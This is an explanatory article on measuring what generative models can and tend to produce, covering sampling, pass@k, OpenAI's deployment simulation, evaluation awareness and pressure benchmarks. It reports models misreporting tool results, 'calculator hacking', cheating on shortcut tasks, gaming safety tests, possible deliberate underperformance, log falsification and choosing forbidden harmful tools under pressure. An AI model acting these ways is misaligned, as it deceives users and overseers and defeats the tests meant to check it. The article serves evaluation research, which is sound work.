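# Measuring what generative models can produce and what they tend to produce

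## What is the difference between what a model can produce and what it tends to produce?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or code after training on a very large collection of existing examples. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known kind. Such a model usually gives two different answers when it is sent the same request twice, because it picks each one partly by chance. A description of the model's behaviour therefore has to cover both what it usually returns and what it could return if asked often enough or in the right way.

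A model's capability is what it can produce under stated conditions, whether or not it usually does. Its propensity, or tendency, is how likely it is to behave in a given way in given circumstances. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes the contrast as what a system can do versus what it tends to do. Elicitation is any deliberate effort to bring out a capability or behaviour, through prompts, tools, more attempts, more computation or further training. A model's default behaviour is what it produces in ordinary use, without elicitation.

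If a chat model refuses a request for malicious code 999 times in 1,000 and writes working code the other time, it has a strong propensity to refuse. Whether it also has the capability to write the code depends on how many attempts are allowed, because a single request will almost certainly be refused, but someone who can keep asking all week will get the code.

### How a model picks an output

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. *The Probabilistic Structure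 of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The probability of every token in an answer depends on the prompt, so rewording a request changes the distribution from which the answer is drawn.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the highest-scoring tokens. The program divides every score by the temperature τ before applying the softmax, so token v gets probability exp(s(v)/τ) divided by the sum of that expression over all tokens. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1, the formula gives them probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The weakest token's probability falls to 0.002 at temperature 0.5 and rises to 0.12 at temperature 2. Raising the temperature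 from 0.5 to 2 therefore makes that token more than fifty times as likely, although the model's scores stay the same.

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. In theory this makes the output repeatable, though *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that commercial services still return varying answers at temperature 0. A tester who records only the greedy answer may also miss what users see, because ordinary sampling may almost never produce that answer. Aboulalaâ gives an example in which the most probable word has probability 0.45 at every step. The greedy ten-word sequence is then at least as probable as any other, but its probability is 0.45 to the tenth power, or roughly one in 2,900.

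Most deployed systems also exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. Without a cutoff, if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one of them, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Aboulalaâ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set temperature to 1.0 by default for programmers who call their models directly but do not disclose the settings of their chat products, and that several leading models now reject any temperature other than 1.0. An outside tester often cannot change the temperature or even find out what it is.

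Other parts of the system also change the probabilities. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, then train it further on examples and rewards that shape its behaviour. They may put the finished model inside a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. A token budget limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. A test's protocol is the full set of its conditions, including the prompt, the number of attempts, any feedback and the scoring method.

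### Three quantities

A tester might want to know one of three things about an output. The first is the rate in ordinary use, which is the share of answers that show the behaviour when real people send their requests at the product's normal settings. The second is the rate under a stated protocol, which is the share that show it when the tester has fixed the conditions, perhaps with a carefully worked prompt and a large budget. The third is whether the output has any appreciable probability at all.

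The word "appreciable" matters because the softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Unless the decoder excludes low-probability tokens, every possible text has some chance of appearing. A program that picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 also has a chance of producing any particular ten-token sentence, about one in 10^47, but nobody would say it is able to write that sentence. A model should therefore count as able to produce something only if the probability is above some minimum. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds. Below the lower one, which is close to zero, a correct answer counts as statistically impossible, and above the higher one, the model counts as reliably able to solve the task. Tasks between the two are those the model sometimes gets right but usually does not. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead calls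 a capability latent if prompting, or steering the model's internal activity, can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it.

The in-between region is where the number of attempts decides what a tester sees. Let p be the probability that one attempt produces the output. The probability that k independent attempts all miss is (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaged over a set of tasks, this is the score that researchers call pass@k. Take p = 0.001:

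| Independent attempts | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a particular output each time it receives a request. A person who sends the request once a day would wait nearly three years, on average, to see that output. A tester who draws 100 samples will miss it about nine times in ten and may report that the model does not produce it. A program that sends the request 10,000 times is almost certain to get the output at least once, and will get it about ten times on average.

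The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p is the same for each one. An average rate doesn't show whether p is constant. A rate of 0.001 across a large set of requests could mean that every request has a one in a thousand chance of producing the output, or that one request in a thousand produces it every time and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating the wrong request 10,000 times would never produce the output, while a person who happened to use the right wording would get it on the first try. Someone also has to recognise the success among the failures, which is easy for code that either runs or crashes and much harder for an essay.

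### Capabilities follow difficulty, propensities follow incentives

Counting outputs gives a rate for one set of conditions. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that capabilities and propensities are dispositions rather than rates. A wine glass has a disposition of this kind, fragility. Even an unbroken glass is fragile, because it would break if something struck it hard enough, and a tester measures its fragility by finding how the chance of breaking grows with the force of the blow. For an AI system, the paper writes this as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the features π of the situation and the fixed properties θ of the system. The tester holds the system constant and varies the situation.

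What separates the two kinds of disposition is which features of the situation change the probability. A capability varies with the demands of the task. For arithmetic, Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying, and reporting the whole curve or a point on it, such as the largest number of steps at which the system still nearly always succeeds. A propensity varies with incentives. For honesty under pressure they would vary how well the user justifies the request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems and whether anything suggests that someone is monitoring the exchange. None of this makes the answer harder to produce. (The behaviour they would actually count in the honesty example is whether the system gives forbidden procedural advice, which many people would call compliance. Choosing v is harder than the notation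 makes it look.)

They also insist that the tester specify which system has the disposition. A base model may be able to generate harmful text that the finished product's filters block. They compare this to a fragile glass inside a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, but a test of the boxed glass measures how the glass and box behave together.

Voudouris and colleagues criticize both of the usual ways of testing. Capability tests mostly report an average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions. Suppose a model gets 62.5% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to testing a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, and reporting its temperature as 62.5% because five of the eight reacted. The number does go up when the tea is hotter, but it depends on which indicators were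 used and gives no way to extend the scale. Jo and Wilson (2025) make the related point in *Position* that reading a score as evidence of capability requires already having some theory of what being capable at the task means.

Tests of harmful propensities mostly rely on red teaming, in which people or programs search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour. The result is a worst case, but the search covers only a tiny and deliberately unusual fraction of the possible situations. Readers can't tell from a shocking transcript whether the behaviour needs elaborate provocation or would occur in many everyday settings.

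The argument is strong when the goal is to explain or extrapolate, but weaker when the goal is only to predict. If the questions in a benchmark resemble what users really ask, the average score estimates how often those users will get a right answer, even though it doesn't explain why the model fails on the rest. The alternative also requires a theory of which features make a task hard for a language model or make the model more likely to misbehave, and Voudouris and colleagues concede that no mature theory like this exists. They give two examples, but both are sketches without data.

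*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models propensities differently from capabilities, because more capability never hurts on a task, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. An investor, for example, can fail by being reckless or by being too hesitant to act. In the standard model of capability, the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), an S-shaped function that rises as ability θ increases relative to difficulty b, where a sets how sharply it rises. For a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)), and rescales the product, so that success is likely only when θ lies between b₁ and b₂. If b₂ goes to infinity, this reduces to the capability model.

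They then wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four tendencies, keeping them easy so that lack of ability would not affect the answers, and gave them to twelve models. Each model answered with no special instructions and again under seven system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's request) that pushed it in steps from one extreme, −3, to the other, +3. By default, Llama 3.3 showed almost no preference between red and blue options, at −0.02, but its measured preference followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of 0.96. Llama 3.2 was extremely risk-seeking by default, at −2.79, and the prompts shifted it just as reliably. A third model, Nemo, was nearly neutral on introversion by default and hardly responded to the prompts, with a correlation of 0.12. Models with similar defaults can therefore respond very differently to instructions, which a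 test of default behaviour alone would not show. Knowing a model's propensities also slightly improved predictions of its success on unfamiliar benchmarks, adding 0.019 to a measure of predictive accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

### Ceiling or floor?

Companies deciding whether to release a model often use capability tests to find the most that a user could get out of it. Testers try as hard as they can to make the model succeed at a task such as planning an attack, and if it still fails, the company treats their best result as an upper bound on what anyone else will achieve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of using prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training of the finished model) and tools to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". It gives the policy only half marks on this point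 because the policy doesn't tie the testers' effort to the effort that real attackers might make.

The complaint about contrived situations has less force against a test meant to find a model's ceiling, because the ceiling only has to be higher than anything a user will reach. It doesn't have to describe what the model tends to produce. But a best result proves only that the model can do at least that much. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it a commonplace that tests bound capability only from below. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) holds that elicitation bounds risk only under strong assumptions, chiefly that the testers tried hard enough and that the model did not underperform on purpose.

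Mahran proves a precise version of the second worry. A model that can draw every distinction its examiner draws could answer as though those were the only distinctions it could draw. If it copies a weaker model exactly, no test of its behaviour will expose it, however hard the testers try. The theorem shows that such a copy is possible in principle, but not whether any actual model could work out the right answers to give.

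A capability result means little unless the protocol is reported with it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further and argues that a capability claim that doesn't explain how the capability was elicited is really a claim about a test configuration.

The right measurement depends on who will use the model. A hospital that wants to know how often a chatbot will give patients a wrong dose needs the rate in ordinary use, measured on the questions patients ask and at the settings they will have. A worst case that took a red team three weeks to find would not help the hospital much. For a criminal who wants one working exploit and can check each attempt automatically, the relevant figure is instead the success rate under a protocol with the criminal's own budget. If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, a few thousand attempts will do. Whether an output has any appreciable probability becomes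 a pressing question when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Users can then choose the temperature, remove the filters and train the model further, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights.

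## How can a model's default behaviour be estimated before release?

Before release, a model has no users, so nobody can count how often it misbehaves in use. Developers have mostly relied on test prompts instead. Staff write some by hand, other models generate some, and some are real requests that an earlier model handled badly. These prompts are good for provoking failures, but they give poor estimates of how often users will encounter them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) attribute this to poor coverage, unrepresentative prompts and evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A prompt set covers only the failures its writers thought of, and a 10% failure rate on it doesn't correspond to any particular rate among users.

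Results on the tests can even worsen while behaviour in real use improves. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set consists of real requests on which earlier models misbehaved. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to its prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate of such answers among real users fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000.

### Replaying old conversations

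Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, start from conversations that people have already had. They call the method deployment simulation. Suppose that GPT-5.2 is in service and GPT-5.4 is the candidate for release:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. Keep each message and everything before it (the prefix), and delete everything after it, including GPT-5.2's reply.
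2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a list of behaviours and a grading prompt for each. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare.

In the paper's notation, r(X → Y) is the rate of a behaviour when model X answers prefixes from model Y's conversations, and r(X) is the rate after X is deployed. The method uses r(5.4 → 5.2) to estimate r(5.4). It replaces only one reply per conversation, so it can't capture how users react to the new model over several turns, although simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

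The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, which reason at length before answering. The study excluded business customers, API use, chats with attachments and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, so "ordinary use" here means only the remaining ChatGPT conversations.

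GPT-5 Thinking checked for 20 kinds of behaviour both before and after release. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. If the grader consistently makes the same mistake, a forecast can match the later measurement even though both are wrong about how often a behaviour such as lying occurs.

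### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a public summary of the work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 7. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were much better than that and some much worse. The rates below are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
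|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. For the types of forbidden content that Challenging Prompts also covers, rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across the releases. Simulation got the direction right in 12 and Challenging Prompts in 7. With the other behaviours included, simulation was right for 84% of the large changes. When Williams and colleagues also counted the small changes in forbidden content, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

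Forecasting no change is a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, simulation came closer than the old GPT-5.2 rate for 11 of 20 behaviours, but it was no better on average under the team's preregistered scoring rule. OpenAI's summary emphasises the behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where simulation was closer for 8 of 11. This comparison favours simulation, because selecting those behaviours guarantees that a forecast of no change misses by at least that factor, and before release nobody knows which behaviours will change that much. Simulation did predict that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as its predecessor, which a forecast of no change could not have done.

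The forecasts were also revised after GPT-5.4's release. The team registered a set in March 2026, before the model came out, and replaced it in April after improving the simulation but before looking at the real rates. It later found and corrected errors in the inputs. On the registered test against Challenging Prompts, the p-value (the probability of an advantage at least this large arising by chance) was 0.13 for the March forecasts, 0.006 for the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues say the last figure should not count as confirmation.

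Most of the largest errors came from the simulator. To show this, the team had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own conversations, so the users' messages were exactly those it had received and any remaining error came from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The largest actual error was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as though it had run a search. The team suspects this error came from a mismatch between its sampling software and the software that serves ChatGPT, and has since fixed the mismatch.

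Calculator hacking is also the method's best result. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies showed that the method would have exposed it before release. But it was fairly common, and it was the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in that traffic, so this one success is little evidence that the method would catch rarer or subtler problems.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 would contain a behaviour that rare once on average, and 37% of the time would not contain it at all. Behaviours that nobody is looking for must be more common to be detected. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice a new behaviour in their audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, so they could rule out only new behaviours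 more common than about one in 35,000. Measuring rarer behaviours calls for methods that deliberately oversample dangerous cases and then correct for the oversampling.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files, websites and databases that keep changing. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the team therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had no other help, a judge model picked the simulated sessions as the real ones only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only connections.

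Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so the team tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, the team correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. This is accurate enough for outsiders to roughly check a developer's claims, but not to estimate a precise rate.

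### When a model recognises the test

Real conversations contain few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled as tests 99% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The traditional tests often contained obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py. Many of the real conversations mislabelled as tests came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

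This evidence has a gap, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own chats in the simulated conversations, whereas a real forecast puts a new model into an older model's conversation. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that the identity of the model that wrote a real transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like it looked to other models. Regenerating up to the last nine messages did not remove the effect. The differences were mainly between Claude and its rivals, so the effect may be smaller between successive GPT-5 models, but the OpenAI comparison doesn't show that.

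Models are also getting better at spotting tests. Li and colleagues had twelve models judge how test-like transcripts were, and scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and the newest model in every commercial family scored highest. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

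Evidence is mixed on whether a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

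*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. The study compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, where an agent must decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, although the usual worry is that models do better when tested. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real work.

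A small experiment from the same month fits this account. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts but barely changed Fable 5.1's, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also states what the benchmark measures, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing about a test from the effect of knowing its purpose.

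Developers' reports don't yet give readers enough information to correct for the effect of evaluation awareness. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the report includes almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

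When a newer model remarks on being tested less often than an older one, it may notice tests less often, or it may just write about them less. The news site Forkast reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found the same ambiguity in OpenAI's o3. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 55% of samples late in one stage of training to 3% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95% to 1%. They could not tell whether the model had stopped reasoning that way or had stopped writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has refused to judge a frontier model's alignment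 because the model so often remarked on being tested.

OpenAI now uses several kinds of measurement together. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

### Modelling the tendency itself

Simulation estimates how often a behaviour occurs but doesn't explain why. The two-curve propensity model of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues is meant to predict how a tendency will affect success on untested tasks. In this model, success requires the tendency, θ, to lie within a band from b₁ to b₂.

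They illustrate the band with a system that is biased toward red and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight bias is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias will. The $200 choice therefore has a wider band, but a system in the middle of either band should always succeed. The plain product of two curves doesn't behave that way, because its peak is lower when the band is narrow. The full formula corrects for this:

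P(success) = σ(a′(θ − b₁)) · σ(a′(b₂ − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), r is half the width of the band, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, which makes the curves steeper when the band is narrow. Dividing by σ(a′r)² sets the peak at 1. With a = 1 and a band from −1 to 1, a system at θ = 0 always succeeds, one at θ = 1 succeeds about 57% of the time, and one at θ = 2 about 7%.

To estimate θ, the researchers had GPT-4.1 use a written rubric to assign each question a band, then found the value of θ that made the model's right and wrong answers most probable. They also tested whether propensities help predict success on other questions. One set had 360 questions, and the accompanying text did not answer half of them, so a model that tends to answer beyond its knowledge should do badly. A predictor that used only the abilities each question required averaged between 0.67 and 0.69, on the scale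 where guessing scores 0.5. Adding the band for that tendency raised the average to between 0.69 and 0.70.

On six ordinary benchmarks, including propensities barely improved the predictor (a gain of 0.0015) when it had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks. The larger gain on unfamiliar benchmarks, mentioned earlier, appeared in ten of twelve models.

### The answer format changes the result

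A measured tendency also depends on which answers the test allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied 24 language models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They ranked each model's stated preferences by asking it which of two values mattered more, and its revealed preferences by having it choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that they agree perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.

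When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in every abstract question and every dilemma, the correlation between its stated values and its choices in the dilemmas was about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers excluded those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could give those answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. The values and dilemmas were the same throughout, so a tester could report that Llama largely acts on its stated values or that it mostly doesn't, depending on whether the abstract questions allowed two answers or four.

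The correlations collapse because many models choose a neutral answer when one is available. They did so between 48% and 100% of the time in the abstract questions, and some Mistral models did so in nearly every dilemma, so the final ranking is based on the few remaining answers. Mahajan and colleagues think that forced choices turn weak or absent preferences into decisive ones. That seems right, but if a model usually replies "it depends", then that is its default behaviour, and a ranking that drops neutral answers describes behaviour that users rarely see.

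### Does a pressured scenario measure a tendency or a possibility?

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests what models do when a harmful action would get the job done. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model copying or spreading itself). Each scenario runs under six kinds of pressure, including lack of time, money or resources and threats to the model's survival, for a total of 5,874 tests. In each test, the model has a job to finish, a safe tool and a harmful tool. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. Both tools are simulated, so the model doesn't need the dangerous skill itself.

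The model is also told in its instructions that either tool will finish the job, but the safe one always returns an error. The error message cites a system fault, so the model has no reason to treat the failure as its own mistake. It then receives up to twelve increasingly insistent messages to finish the job. The test ends when the model calls the harmful tool or the messages run out. The model must therefore choose between breaking a rule and leaving the job undone.

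Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for choosing the harmful tool, at 79.0%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the tools had alarming names and 59.3% when they had harmless-sounding ones, although the warnings about the consequences stayed the same. In one scenario, one tool's name changed from "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode". Dangerous functions in real software often have dull names, so the lower score is probably a poor guide to what o4-mini would do in a workplace.

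These scores measure a tendency, but only under the conditions of the test. Repeated pressure also gives a model many chances to fail. If it had a 12% chance of giving in at each of twelve levels, it would give in at some point in 78% of runs. A rise in that chance from one level to the next is better evidence of how the model responds to incentives than the final total.

A high score on such a test shows only that the behaviour is possible in ordinary use. Its rate among users depends on how often each kind of situation arises and how often the model misbehaves in it. Deployment simulation takes the mix of situations from real traffic, whereas PropensityBench sets its own. If working agents met something like these scenarios in one task in 1,000, a model that misbehaved in 79% of them would do so in 79 of every 100,000 tasks, which is more than twice GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking.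 If agents met such scenarios in one task in a million, the behaviour would be too rare for deployment simulation to measure.

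## What do many independent attempts reveal?

Deployment simulation estimates how a model behaves in ordinary use, but it reveals little about what someone could get by repeating the same request. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the rest, while a second has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both score 50% with one attempt per task. If each task allows ten attempts and one success is enough, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%.

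Real models fall between the two. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. On average, 27% of the model's attempts at a problem succeed. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them with ten attempts at each. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128.

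### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples for each task and count the tasks with at least one success. The result is noisy, because each task contributes only a yes or a no. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, use a better method. They draw a larger number of samples, n, and count the c correct ones. Then they work out how likely it is that k samples picked at random from the n would all be failures. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, there are C(n, k) possible picks, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The estimate for one task is therefore

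pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3, there are 120 possible picks and 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 0.533.

Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average. Here the observed rate is 0.2, and the formula gives 0.488. This method is equivalent to putting each sample back before picking the next, so it can count the same failure twice.

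If the true rate is exactly 0.2, the true pass@3 is 0.488. Over many batches of ten samples, the shortcut averages 0.451, while the estimator averages 0.488. The shortcut is too low on average because the number of successes varies from batch to batch and (1 − p)^k is a curve, so the errors don't cancel. For a batch with exactly two successes, the shortcut is right and the estimator is too high, but a tester who doesn't know the true rate can't tell which batches match it.

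The pass@k estimator needs at least k samples per task, so it can't extrapolate to values of k larger than the number of samples. If every sample fails, the estimate is zero for every k, even if the true success rate is small but not zero. The estimator also requires independent attempts at the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against treating a single program's test cases as the n samples in the formula, because a program that passes seven of ten tests is one failed attempt.

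Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's output. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. For a smaller version of the model, the best temperature was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for 100, since a higher temperature makes samples more varied and only one of the 100 has to pass. Testing 100 samples at the temperature that is best for one will therefore underestimate how many problems the model can solve.

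### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) did the first systematic study at a much larger scale. They used five sets of tasks: two of mathematics word problems (GSM8K and MATH) and one each of formal proofs, competitive programming (CodeContests) and real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite). They drew 10,000 independent samples per problem, except for the bugs, where each attempt is a long exchange with software tools and they drew 250. They measured coverage, also called pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct.

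| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| All eight Pythia models, CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

With 250 attempts per bug, a weaker model fixed more of the SWE-bench Lite bugs than the best system of the time, which fixed 43% in one attempt. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

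The Pythia results need more caution. Pythia-160M is a very small language model, and the MATH grader checks only the final answer, so some of its successes at 10,000 attempts may be lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the worked solutions behind correct answers and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, but those solutions came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the easier GSM8K problems. On CodeContests, where a lucky guess would have to be a working program, no Pythia model solved any problems.

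Switching to another model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B across the MATH problems. Mixing the two raised the success rate by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent. Software agents also share failures. Iyengar examined the results of 175 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark of 500 bugs, and found 26 that none of them had fixed.

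### Why the average follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that coverage c after k attempts often fits the formula c ≈ exp(ak^b), where a and b are negative constants. This means −log c follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −log c by the same factor. Once a model has solved most of the tasks, −log c is nearly equal to the share still unsolved.

The slow decline is odd, because on any single task the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this exponential decline on each MATH problem they checked.

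Their explanation is that the tasks differ in difficulty. A model is almost certain to solve a task within k attempts if the task's success probability p is well above 1/k, and almost certain not to if p is well below 1/k, so the share of tasks still unsolved is roughly the share with p below 1/k. Making ten times as many attempts divides this threshold by ten, and the number of newly solved tasks depends on how many lie between the old threshold and the new one. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1).

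The Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, makes the calculation explicit. Suppose the success probabilities have density p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β), where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average chance that k attempts all fail is

F(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k · p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β) dp = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

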